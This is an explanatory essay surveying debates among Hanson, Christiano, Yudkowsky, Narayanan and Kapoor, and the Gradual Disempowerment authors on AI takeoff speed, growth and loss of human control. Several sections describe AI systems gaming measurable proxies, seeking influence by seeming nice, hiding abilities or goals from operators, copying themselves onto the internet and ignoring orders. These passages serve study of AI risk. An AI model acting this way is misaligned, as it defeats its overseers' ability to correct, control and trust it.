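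Economists call this an AK model. Output is *A* × *K*, where *K* is the stock of capital, which now includes the workers, and *A* is what each unit of capital produces. If the economy reinvests a share *s* of its output and a share *d* of its capital wears out, capital grows at the rate *sA* − *d*. Suppose each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a month, the economy reinvests 80% of this output, and 5% of capital wears out each month. Capital and output then grow by 35% a month and double in a little over two months.

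Hanson thinks very fast growth needs only machines that do most mental work as well as people do, so his forecast does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Better and cheaper computers would add to the growth.

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson guessed that the most likely way to get machine workers within a century was brain emulation. A brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as the original would. The first one might cost many billions of dollars to build, and the millionth a few thousand or less. The argument about growth is much the same for other kinds of AI.

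### Adoption over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between what AI models can do, what useful products developers make from them, and how far people and organizations change their work to use those products. Models can improve within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor think widespread adoption takes decades. A model that passes a bar exam doesn't by itself change how any law firm works. The standard precedent is the electric motor, which brought factory owners large gains only after they had rebuilt their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge and to spend a larger share of their work supervising AI. In June 2026, their newsletter's tagline still described AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

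An Oxford academic makes a related argument about growth in The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026). Manufacturing, law and banking together make up roughly 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only about 20%. Much of the rest, such as child care, construction and hospitality, would hardly change.

The limit can be even tighter. If AI does a fifth of all work at no cost, the displaced workers move to the other four fifths, and people want both kinds of output in fixed proportions, total output rises by only a quarter. If AI does 90% of the work, output rises tenfold, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold. Economists call this drag from the slowest sectors a Baumol effect, and it makes growth depend heavily on the last few tasks that AI still can't do.

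Hanson also argues that no improvement confined to one small sector could start a new growth mode. Even radical nanotechnology wouldn't, he says, because it would only make manufacturing cheaper. He expects AI to be different because it could replace human labour everywhere, and wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries. So he and the sceptics disagree mostly about whether, and how soon, machines will learn to do jobs such as laying bricks and looking after the elderly.

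Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about cases where people have to adopt AI. A hospital might well need ten years to reorganize around it. A new company whose managers, engineers and clerks are all software would have nothing to reorganize, although regulators could still keep it out of the market. AI laboratories can also adopt their own products quickly, and the feedback loop that worries Christiano, in which AI speeds up AI research, happens mainly inside these laboratories.

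### Lumpiness

Hanson argues that even a very fast transition need not have a single winner, mainly because technical progress is not very *lumpy*: most of its value comes from many small advances, not a few large ones. Suppose two equally good laboratories are competing, and a coin toss decides which of them makes each discovery. If all the value comes from one discovery, one laboratory gets all of it, but if it comes from a hundred discoveries of equal size, the split will be no wider than 55 to 45 about seven times in ten. The gap narrows further when the laboratories copy each other's discoveries.

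Hanson's evidence comes mostly from fields other than AI. Research finds that most innovation consists of small advances. The performance of the best locomotives has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and even the biggest jumps were a small part of the total improvement. Citations, a rough measure of how much an idea matters, are distributed in much the same way in every academic field, and the most-cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of the total. Big ideas also usually need many small ones before they work. Hanson noted in *Foom Update* (2022) that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best.

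Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that also taught itself Go, as evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how common big earthquakes are, although two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

The citation evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Hanson concedes, citations might reflect only how a paper ranks within its field. Every field would then show the same pattern, however lumpy its progress was. Small advances can also add up to a sudden result. Physicists made many improvements on the way to the first atomic bomb, and none of them alone produced a nuclear explosion, but together they took the yield from zero to about 20 kilotons. If AI has a similar threshold, a laboratory could cross it with a discovery no bigger than earlier ones.

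Hanson's own forecast creates another difficulty, because a lead in time matters more when the economy grows faster. If the economy doubles every three months, a six-month lead amounts to a fourfold advantage in output unless rivals can copy the leader quickly. Hanson could answer that a company producing a thousandth of world output would then produce only about four thousandths, which isn't enough to overpower everyone else. But this answer works only if the leading companies start small.

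Some people who expect AI to advance very soon also argue that competition reduces the risk. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI (not the Narayanan who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*), told Shapira in late 2026 that he expects self-improving AI within a year, but he put his p(doom) at about zero, or 5% at the high end. He argues that no single AI can take control of the future because AI is a "multiplayer game" and somebody has to pay for every data centre. But competition offers people little reassurance if all the strong players are AIs.

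### Hired agents

In the future Hanson describes, AI systems are workers and usually somebody's property. Companies and their customers choose how the systems behave, test them in unusual situations, and replace the ones they are unhappy with. Law and competition limit the harm any of them can do.

Hanson treats disloyal AI as a *principal-agent problem*. A principal, such as a company's owner, relies on an agent, such as its chief executive, who has her own interests and whom the owner can't always watch. Executives therefore take more than they would under perfect supervision. Hanson calls the excess "leader rents" and treats its size as a rough sign of how well people control their organizations. The rents are higher in nonprofits and publicly traded companies than in private ones, and generals occasionally take over a country. But competition between organizations mostly keeps rents tolerable.

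AI agents could be harder to control than human ones, since people would be slower, less competent and culturally more distant from them. Hanson thinks people could afford it if agents took two or four times as much in rents. Suppose agents take 10% of a business's earnings today and would take 40% in the AI economy. The owners' share would fall from 90% to 60%, but if the economy doubled every three months, growth would make up the loss in less than two months. He adds that research on principal-agent problems has not shown that they get worse when the agent is smarter, a point he also made against Christiano in 2019.

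Hanson compares human tasks to land and machine ability to a rising sea. When machines take over some tasks, they can raise the pay for others. Mass-produced cars, for example, lowered the wages of saddle makers but raised those of machinists and designers. If machines take over every task, however, wages fall below what a person needs to live on, and people would have to live on their assets. Economic growth would then help only those who own something. If the economy doubled every three months, a thousand dollars that grew with it would become a million in two and a half years, but someone who started with nothing would gain nothing. Hanson therefore wants people to insure themselves against losing their jobs to AI.

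He also points out that large organizations are already "super-intelligences" compared with one person, and people mostly keep them under control. Shapira replies that AI will be far more intelligent than any organization, so we can learn little from the comparison. Organizations are also made of people, who can leak a plan, go on strike or refuse an order. An organization made of AIs might not have that safeguard.

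### Whether AIs would respect human property

An owner who loses 40% to disloyal agents can still collect the other 60% if somebody enforces her claim. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks Hanson takes this enforcement too much for granted. Laws and social pressure protect people today, but they may not bind AIs that hold most of the hard power. Hanson also argues that AIs will have roughly human values because companies will train them to fit into a human economy. Carlsmith thinks this inference is too quick. Many employees do excellent work without sharing their employer's aims.

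Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that wars happen between groups that live largely apart. Nobody fears that short people will murder the tall in their sleep, because short and tall people trade with, befriend and marry one another. He thinks robots well integrated into the economy would also be unlikely to exterminate us. But in the same article he imagines robots that would live largely apart from people. Billions of tiny ones would live in skyscrapers at rents that exclude most humans, and others would live and work entirely in virtual environments.

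Hanson also argues that AIs would gain little by freeing themselves from their owners. AI workers would be easy to copy, so competition would hold their pay close to the cost of running them. People could do well by owning other things. This may explain why AIs wouldn't fight for their freedom, but they would still have an obvious reason to want human assets, because they would be a huge population of capable workers with almost no wealth beside a much weaker population that owns a great deal.

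The best defence of human property may be that AIs would need property law themselves. AIs that trade with each other need somebody to enforce their contracts, and an AI that saw other AIs rob one class of owners might worry that its own class would be next.

But a group can respect property among its members and ignore everyone else's. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory without inviting any African ruler. Nor did Britain and France need an alliance to take land from weaker peoples in the eighteenth century, when they were fighting each other around the world.

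A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson by arguing that AIs would not form a natural coalition. Smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they organized, but they don't think of themselves as a group, and they want different things. Future conflicts might therefore have both AIs and people on each side. Another commenter replies that even if the AIs never united, the result could look the same to humans unless many of the AIs were robustly aligned.

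Colonial history mostly supports the second commenter, although rivalry protected some weaker states. Siam stayed independent between British Burma and French Indochina, partly because neither power wanted the other to have it, but it lost territory to both.

AIs may also be much more alike than smart people are. Hanson himself expects companies to train a few machines intensely and then make many copies of the best. A million copies of one system would start with the same values, including any its makers failed to notice, so they could cooperate much more easily. Competition protects people from this only if rival companies' systems differ in ways that make cooperation harder.

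### Value drift

In the more recent *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that most of the issues people have with AI are issues with the future, which AI may only bring sooner. He says descendants have always grown more capable than their living ancestors, changed their values even when the ancestors disapproved, and eventually won most conflicts with them. He counts AIs as our descendants and expects the same of them, so he does not promise that humans will stay in charge.

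Hanson argues that every generation faces *value drift*, and that preventing it would require unprecedented power over later generations. Researchers who expect foom hope to stop one system's values from drifting as it improves itself. If there are many AIs of similar ability, Hanson thinks only strong global governance could stop the drift, and he doesn't expect that soon.

This makes Hanson's reassurance about property less convincing, because descendants who win most conflicts could also win the ones over property. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira reports Hanson's p(doom) as under 1%. That is hard to reconcile with *AI is Acceleration* unless losing to one's descendants doesn't count as doom. Human parents usually keep their savings until they die, but their children grow up slowly, under the same laws, and often love them.

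Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or fearing it because it is different. Carlsmith replies that some differences justify fear, for example if a neighbour likes to murder people. He adds that those most worried about AI, including Yudkowsky, don't object to minds made of silicon and are generally happy to care about the welfare of such minds.

Carlsmith takes the point about future humans more seriously. He considers the possibility that, even without AI, our descendants' values would change so much that we would find their world worthless, however long we thought about it. If we care what the future is like, he says, that would be a reason to want more control over it rather than to relax about AI.

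Hanson asks whether we're glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith answers that almost any creature, even one that maximized suffering, would be glad that nobody replaced it with one that had different values. The better test is whether the Greeks would be glad about how values changed if they understood everything. Aristotle defended slavery, but a good enough argument might have changed his mind, and he would then be pleased that later generations abolished it. Hanson can't easily accept this answer, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future people will want.

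### Waiting for concrete systems

Hanson thinks most work on controlling advanced AI should wait. In the year 1000, he argues, nobody could have done much to work out how to control cars or international courts. Control usually depends on the details of the thing being controlled, so the work goes better with a real example to study. Money saved now will also pay for more work later. He makes an exception for foom, in which AI could arrive in a single jump at any moment. If the average wait were 200 years, the chance of it arriving next year would be 0.5%, which he agrees is high enough to justify starting early. If progress comes in smaller steps, he expects people to see clear signs of trouble in time.

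He also thinks early alarm does harm. Fear of nuclear disaster led to regulations that, in his view, have blocked most of nuclear power's potential for seventy years, and regulation could hold AI back in the same way. Premature warnings might also teach the public to ignore later ones.

Shapira objects that nobody in an earlier century had to prepare for something much more intelligent than people that would probably arrive within a decade or two and could drive them extinct if they failed to control it. Hanson rejects most of that description. But his case for waiting has become weaker even by his own standard. In 2023 he said he would rather work harder on controls "when we better see concrete serious control problems to manage". Companies now sell AI agents that researchers can study in detail, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a concrete, serious control problem.

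He also expects a transition of about a decade to leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal misalignment. That may be true in the early years, but near the end, when output doubles every three months, the economy would grow sixteenfold during a year-long test, and the system being tested would probably be obsolete before the results came in.

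## Steady progress that ends in takeover

Christiano, like Hanson, expects AI to transform the economy before any system could overpower everyone else. But he doesn't think this will keep people in control. Companies could make steady progress, sell useful products and fix most of the faults they find, and AI could still take over at the end.

### World output as a yardstick

In "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano calls a takeoff slow if a four-year doubling of world output ends before the first one-year doubling begins. He chose output because he thinks it is a good guide to AI's other effects, including military advantages.

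"Slow" describes how the world looks just before superhuman AI arrives. If takeoff is fast, the world looks much as it did in 2018, except that one project is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If takeoff is slow, weaker AI systems have already transformed the world. Yudkowsky objected in September 2021 that this comparison treats the arrival of superhuman AI as a fixed date. He would draw the slow curve so that it starts rising shortly before the fast one peaks and reaches the top later. Christiano's view therefore implies more change before superhuman AI, but not necessarily more change by 2030. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because "slow" leads people to expect AI later.

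Even a slow takeoff could surprise almost everyone. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model in which AI can replace any worker, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year while human output stays at 100:

| Years before the first one-year doubling begins | AI output | Growth in total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 2% |
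| 3 | 3.7 | 7% |
| 2 | 11 | 20% |
| 1 | 33 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the four years before the explosive year, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This takeoff therefore barely counts as slow, though AI makes up only about 1% of the economy at the start of those four years. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the takeoff would count as fast, even though growth would be just as smooth. So the definition depends partly on how quickly AI grows, not only on whether it jumps.

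Christiano set his threshold at roughly the point where a fast takeoff would have no plausible historical precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, working with the research group AI Impacts, checked whether world output had ever doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. Another case probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the time farming began. Estimates for such early dates are sparse, but they suggest that fast takeoffs have happened, though rarely.

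Output may also be the wrong thing to watch. Yudkowsky expects it to grow at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies, because bureaucracy will hold weaker systems back. Christiano's recent forecasts also fit poorly with his own definition. If superintelligence appeared in 2027, as he now thinks it might, and doubled output within the next twelve months, the takeoff would count as fast because a four-year doubling would not have come first.

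### The argument against a jump

Christiano expects steady progress because many people are trying to make AI useful. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful system, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one, which would bring almost as much growth and military power.

Christiano argues that progress tends to be smooth on whatever measure designers are working to improve, and can be abrupt on others. AI companies are working to improve usefulness, so he expects it to rise smoothly. Humans look like a counterexample, because their brains are similar to chimpanzees' but only humans build rockets. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, so an abrupt jump there is consistent with his view.

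Yudkowsky accepts that some weaker system always comes first, but denies that it must have much effect. He says that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical in Chicago, there was a reactor that was almost critical. AlphaGo added few new ideas to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go. He also thinks the human case shows more than Christiano admits. Like Byrnes, he infers from it that a small change in design can bring very general abilities, and researchers might find such a change before weaker AI has had time to spread through the economy.

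These examples show that jumps can happen, but not that one is likely in a crowded industry. Christiano's argument is strongest where many companies already compete over small improvements, as they do far more with language models today than they did with Go programs in 2015. He knew of no economically important case in which a new algorithm suddenly made typical problems about a hundred times faster to solve, and said his view would probably change a lot if such cases were common.

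### Getting what is easy to measure

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways in which people could lose control without one AI taking its makers by surprise.

In one scenario, AI becomes extremely good at whatever people can measure. It can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it soon becomes clear which messages work. But it can't learn this way how to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because that depends on what kind of society he wants, and nobody can score the answer. Similarly, reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crimes, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than control over resources.

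Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 800 of them. Preventing a tenth of the burglaries would cut reports to 720. Making the report form so tedious that only half of all victims finish it would cut them to 500. If the police reward an AI system for reducing reports, it will make the form tedious. Somebody would probably notice that trick and forbid it, but the system would keep looking for others, and those would be harder to spot.

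Christiano expects people to keep up for a while by improving their measures and banning the worst abuses. Eventually this job also becomes too complicated for them, so they hand it to AI systems that pursue some other measure. Companies then profit largely by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they are changing the world. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a time. Any country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

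Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) why people couldn't simply reverse this. He compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees who do nearly all the work. Their employers would have no other way to get it done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

The historical record counts against this story. Societies have relied on more and more such measures since the Industrial Revolution, and pursued them harder and harder, yet life has kept improving. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, raised this problem, according to Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson's *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Another objection, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is that human reasoning need not stay as weak as it is now, because people could use AI to improve it. Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, doubts that the world could stay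 halfway to disaster for long. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose everything else.

Shah and Shulman are right that honest AI advisers would solve most of the problem. But people may not be able to tell an adviser that gives them the truth from one that gives them what they will rate as true. Whether AI improves human reasoning or replaces it depends on whether developers can train advisers to be honest.

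All of this could happen quickly. Christiano told Shulman that the last stretch in which people could still have changed course might take about a year. He wrote that if a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that captures the sun's energy) exists in 2050, perhaps nobody will care what happened in 2048. Kulveit and his co-authors later developed a full theory of a similar loss of control.

### Systems that seek influence

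The other failure Christiano describes begins in training, which tries out enormous numbers of ways for an AI to behave and keeps those that score well. Some behaviors it tries might involve seeking influence, and these would score well too, since pleasing its trainers is a good way for an AI to gain influence.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals would lead a system to do so, whereas the goal its makers intend is a narrow target. Training changes a system little by little, though, so it may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to scheme. But if its understanding of the intended goal is still imperfect when it becomes able to scheme, a little more influence-seeking would improve its score as much as a slightly better understanding would.

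Influence-seeking systems would be hard to get rid of. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain power. A detector for such systems works only as long as it can outthink them. People may need AI to build one that can, and that detector might seek influence too.

At first the influence-seekers make themselves useful. Now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People deal with these small failures, perhaps so well that they never see a medium-sized one. Meanwhile, people come to depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seekers can gain more from a catastrophe than from good behaviour. A war or a serious cyberattack makes a few systems misbehave, which puts others into situations unlike their training,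 and the failures spread. Christiano also imagines a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

Commenting on the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would try to prevent one. He argued that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, but that doesn't make coups likely. Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that AI systems might act because they expected people to take back influence from them, or because they wanted what people owned. He added that many Chinese commanders became warlords around the same time without any strong means of coordinating.

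Ngo's objection is stronger for a mixture of rival systems than for many copies of one system, which could cooperate easily. Having many systems also makes supervision harder. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each deployment. The crowded economy that reassures Hanson would have more systems and less human work per deployment.

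### Hanson on smarter agents

Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019). He read both stories as claims that AI agents would cheat their human principals so badly that the humans would have been better off never hiring them. He again cited economic research on principal-agent problems, which usually assumes perfectly rational agents and still finds only modest rents. Agents are harder to control when information is hidden, results are noisy, alternative agents are lacking, or agents can easily coordinate.

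Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old who has inherited a fortune or a kingdom and needs people to manage it. He suspects the child does better with more capable managers. He says those who think AI is different should have to show why.

Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, answers with examples of real child monarchs in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his own protector, the future Richard III. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after a reign of 36 days. Armstrong thinks economists find modest rents because they study places where courts and police punish flagrant theft. One commenter fairly objected that, to show that the gap in ability does the harm, Armstrong would need evidence that advisers depose child rulers more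 often than adult ones.

Carlier and Davidson also found that the research on agents covers less than Hanson suggests. They searched extensively and talked to specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in the assumptions can also reverse a model's conclusion. They suggest a closer comparison might be military security, where guards have sometimes killed the leaders they were protecting.

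Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his story doesn't depend on unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and people would then share the world with a powerful competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

People could grow richer while losing influence. Suppose they start out owning everything, AI systems keep a tenth of the growth on people's assets, and everyone reinvests. After ten doublings of total wealth, people are 512 times as rich but own half of all wealth. After fifty doublings, they own about 3% of it. In the economy Hanson describes, where output doubles every three months, the first ten doublings take two and a half years.

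This answers Hanson's charge that the story requires apocalyptic rents. It also moves the dispute to what AI systems would do with their wealth, which agency models don't cover. Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems will not get rich without rents, because their owners will collect the income. Hanson can still question whether the systems would accumulate any wealth, since owners may switch a system off when it finishes a job, and competition between easily copied agents should keep rents low.

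### What Christiano grants Yudkowsky

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) opens with nineteen agreements, some of which would surprise readers who think of him as the debate's optimist. He says powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this could well look like an abrupt coup that leaves people little opportunity to resist. He complains that people keep replacing this possibility with more boring stories that fit their own narratives.

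Christiano also thinks most intellectuals greatly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognizable. He expects years rather than decades, with a real chance of months. Killer robots might make a coup easier, but he doubts that waiting for them would delay one much. He thinks AI would go from only doing research to controlling everything in less than a year.

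### Learning before the critical try

Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn useful things before it. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, set standards for understanding the inside of an AI system, and work on open theoretical questions. They can even study deception in advance, which Yudkowsky expects to hide the other problems. If they solve it, they can study the problems it was hiding.

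Christiano worries that nothing forces companies to do this work. An aircraft maker can't sell planes that don't fly, but an AI company can probably build valuable products without solving alignment. He concludes that the critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for scientists.

Yudkowsky had described in 2021 how the experiments could mislead people. He expects an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean to arrive before one that can hide its actions completely, perhaps by only two hours. The first system would do nothing suspicious, because it would not want its operators to catch it. An even weaker system might avoid a few actions that its operators would recognize as bad, and they would probably congratulate themselves on how well it was behaving. If they understood the warning and stopped, he thinks somebody else would carry on.

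Christiano's partial answer is that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which works against any system that hides its abilities. People should therefore see slightly weaker abilities before they see dangerous ones. But a system that shows its abilities can still hide its goals, so Yudkowsky's concern about concealment partly remains. This makes experiments on deception especially valuable, because a researcher who deliberately trains a model to deceive already knows what a good test should find.

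### Help from weaker AI

Christiano expects AI to help with alignment well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, by suggesting ideas, finding faults in them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He adds that in almost every field it is much easier to check a good idea than to come up with it.

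Suppose that at today's pace dangerous AI is ten years away and a solution to alignment is twenty years away. If AI doubles the speed of both capabilities and alignment research, dangerous AI will arrive in five years and the solution in ten, which is still too late. For the solution to arrive in time, AI has to speed up alignment research at least twice as much as capabilities research. The example supports Christiano's narrower claim that faster research doesn't by itself make the situation worse if it speeds up both, though he accepts that it doesn't solve the problem.

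Checking proposals may be harder in alignment than he suggests. Engineers can test a new battery by charging it, but they can't test a proposal for controlling superintelligence by letting a superintelligence try to escape. Reviewers can still check a proof or reproduce an experiment on a weaker system, so AI should help most with proposals that can be broken into steps they can check in these ways.

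### Self-improvement as ordinary research

Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can improve itself starts a new kind of process. Christiano expects such an AI to do research much as people do, by running experiments and making many small improvements. He thinks AI systems will gradually get better at improving themselves, so "smart enough to improve itself" isn't an important threshold. By the time an AI could design better chips for itself, engineers would already be using slightly weaker AI to design them.

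Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that humans have no experience with anything like this. Nobody can read the brain's source code, copy it and try out changes on the copies. In a scenario he sketched, a laboratory tries an AI on a dozen internal projects, then sets a newer version to work on improving itself. The results are exciting, so the laboratory gives it ten times as much computing power. The next system understands that it should hide its abilities, copies itself onto the internet and continues improving there. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one example, meant to show that a small technical step can have very large effects.

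The story doesn't show that the step is likely to be so large. The company's earlier versions would already have been good AI researchers, and Christiano expects such systems to make superhuman contributions in other fields too, including alignment. Yudkowsky's argument requires them to be much better at improving AI than at anything that would help people control it, an assumption Christiano finds mostly unjustified. Still, this could happen through getting what is easy to measure, if companies gave AI systems clear scores for capability research but had no equally clear score for alignment.

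### No single decisive act

Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's idea that a careful company would need a pivotal act. He thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in many ways, none of them decisive. They could advance alignment research or demonstrate the risk convincingly. They could also use up the "free energy" that a hostile AI would need for explosive growth. For example, if aligned systems have already found and fixed most security flaws, a hostile one will have fewer computers to take over.

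Christiano also thinks the plan is politically naive. A company able to destroy everyone's advanced chips could also dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He says Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to prepare in secret and how strongly states would respond. Persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival.

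Yudkowsky's best evidence against relying on governments was Covid, which he took to show that a shock doesn't make politicians adopt the policies experts want. Christiano had written that everyone would probably be "freaking out" once AI began to transform the world. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that the world had panicked about the virus, but rich countries had not scrambled to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

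Christiano largely accepts this. In 2019 he thought it was 50-50 whether humanity would meet a challenge of this size, and the pandemic lowered his confidence. So he has little faith in governments, but even less in a company that plans to overpower them. Yudkowsky now asks governments for a treaty, which brings him closer to Christiano on this point.

### Christiano's probabilities

In 2023 Christiano published separate probabilities for outcomes that people often combine into a single p(doom). *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the breakdown. "Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

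| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that people build; 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without takeover; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

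The three totals overlap, so they can't be added together. Only half of the 22% for takeover involves most people dying within ten years. More than half of the 46% involves no takeover, so much of the danger that worried Christiano would remain even if alignment were solved.

Such distinctions easily get lost. Christiano told a podcast that there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance" of a takeover with many or most humans dead, but Al-Sibai's article quoting him is titled *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, which gives only the top of the range.

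Christiano's figures also took into account people's efforts to prevent a takeover. Without those efforts, he put the chance that systems built by humans would take over at about 50% instead of 15%, which is close to his conditional 50% estimate of November 2026.

Christiano's unconditional estimate has become more alarming, mainly because it now covers a shorter period. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance, with no deadline, that people would build AI systems that take over. In September 2026 he gave a 15% chance of a loss of control within three years. The two events are not defined identically, but he now seems to expect about as much danger by 2029 as he once expected from all AI systems built by people rather than by other AIs.

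### Whether the speed matters

A person could accept either man's account of takeoff and still think the danger deserves a great deal of effort, but the two accounts suggest different kinds of effort. Astral Codex Ten notes that a slower takeoff makes it less important to get every technical detail right in advance and more useful to build influence over governments and companies.

A slow takeoff isn't safer than a fast one in every way. If one aligned system appears suddenly, it has only humans to compete with. If many systems develop side by side, the aligned ones have to compete with unaligned ones that companies are already using, and safety measures may slow the aligned ones down. Christiano agrees that neither case is strictly easier. He warns against relying on plans that work in only one of them, because the real world will probably be messier than both.

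The dispute matters most for drastic plans, such as one that would prevent an AI takeover half the time and cause an equally bad disaster the other half. MIRI puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 95%, so for Yudkowsky this plan would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from about 5% to 50%. Christiano put the chance of takeover at 22% in 2023, and for someone with that estimate the plan would lower the chance of avoiding disaster from 78% to 50%.

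## Loss of human influence without a takeover

Yudkowsky and Christiano both fear that AI systems will take power from people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also give up power gradually, as companies, governments and individuals keep replacing humans with AI because it does each job better or more cheaply. This could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone or leaping ahead of the others. After enough replacements, people would no longer be able to steer the economy, culture or the state, and they would have no way to regain control.

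### Why institutions serve people

Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately make them do so, by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. But institutions also depend on people. Factories depend on workers, armies on soldiers and treasuries on taxpayers, so even a greedy owner or a cruel ruler has some reason to keep people alive, trained and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues, who use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as AI systems, call the deliberate controls explicit alignment and the effect of this dependence implicit alignment. They think the dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

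Their argument has six steps:

1. Institutions now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so through explicit controls and through their need for human work and thought.
3. AI reduces the need, and the explicit controls then weaken too. A strike threatens only an employer who needs the strikers.
4. Some institutions already profit from harming people, and AI will make them better at it.
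5. When one institution stops serving people, it pulls the others along.
6. If they all drift in the same direction, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to stay alive.

The claim that explicit controls such as voting depend on people being needed is the most original part of this argument and the hardest to test. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote, which suggests that votes give people some influence even when their work isn't needed. But retired people live among workers, soldiers and taxpayers whom the state does need, and no country has ever held elections in which none of the voters were useful to it.

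### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. The economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of strangers find it worthwhile to grow, ship and brew it, and because the customer earns money doing other work that people will pay for.

If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left the more complicated ones to people. AI may take over those too, including hiring and investment decisions.

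Companies that keep humans in charge would lose to faster and cheaper rivals. The law adds to this pressure, because employers owe human workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social security contributions, but almost nothing comparable to AI systems. Also, if students expect AI to do accounting, they won't train as accountants, and companies will then need AI to do the accounts.

People could be at risk even while wages are good. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

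"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a mild and a severe possible outcome. In the mild one, relative disempowerment, people grow richer while directing a shrinking share of the economy, much as in Christiano's story of ordinary rents. In the severe one, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities, though entertainment and drugs might still be cheap.

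### Culture

Ideas and customs compete for people's attention. Some, such as recipes and money, spread because they are useful, and others spread because they exploit human weaknesses. But there has always been a limit on harmful ideas, because a creed that ruined the communities that believed in it would tend to die out with them.

AI could remove this limit by writing, spreading and eventually consuming culture. A creed hostile to people could then survive without them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the review of principal-agent research that tested Hanson's argument, calls this a great point, although he doubts much of the rest.

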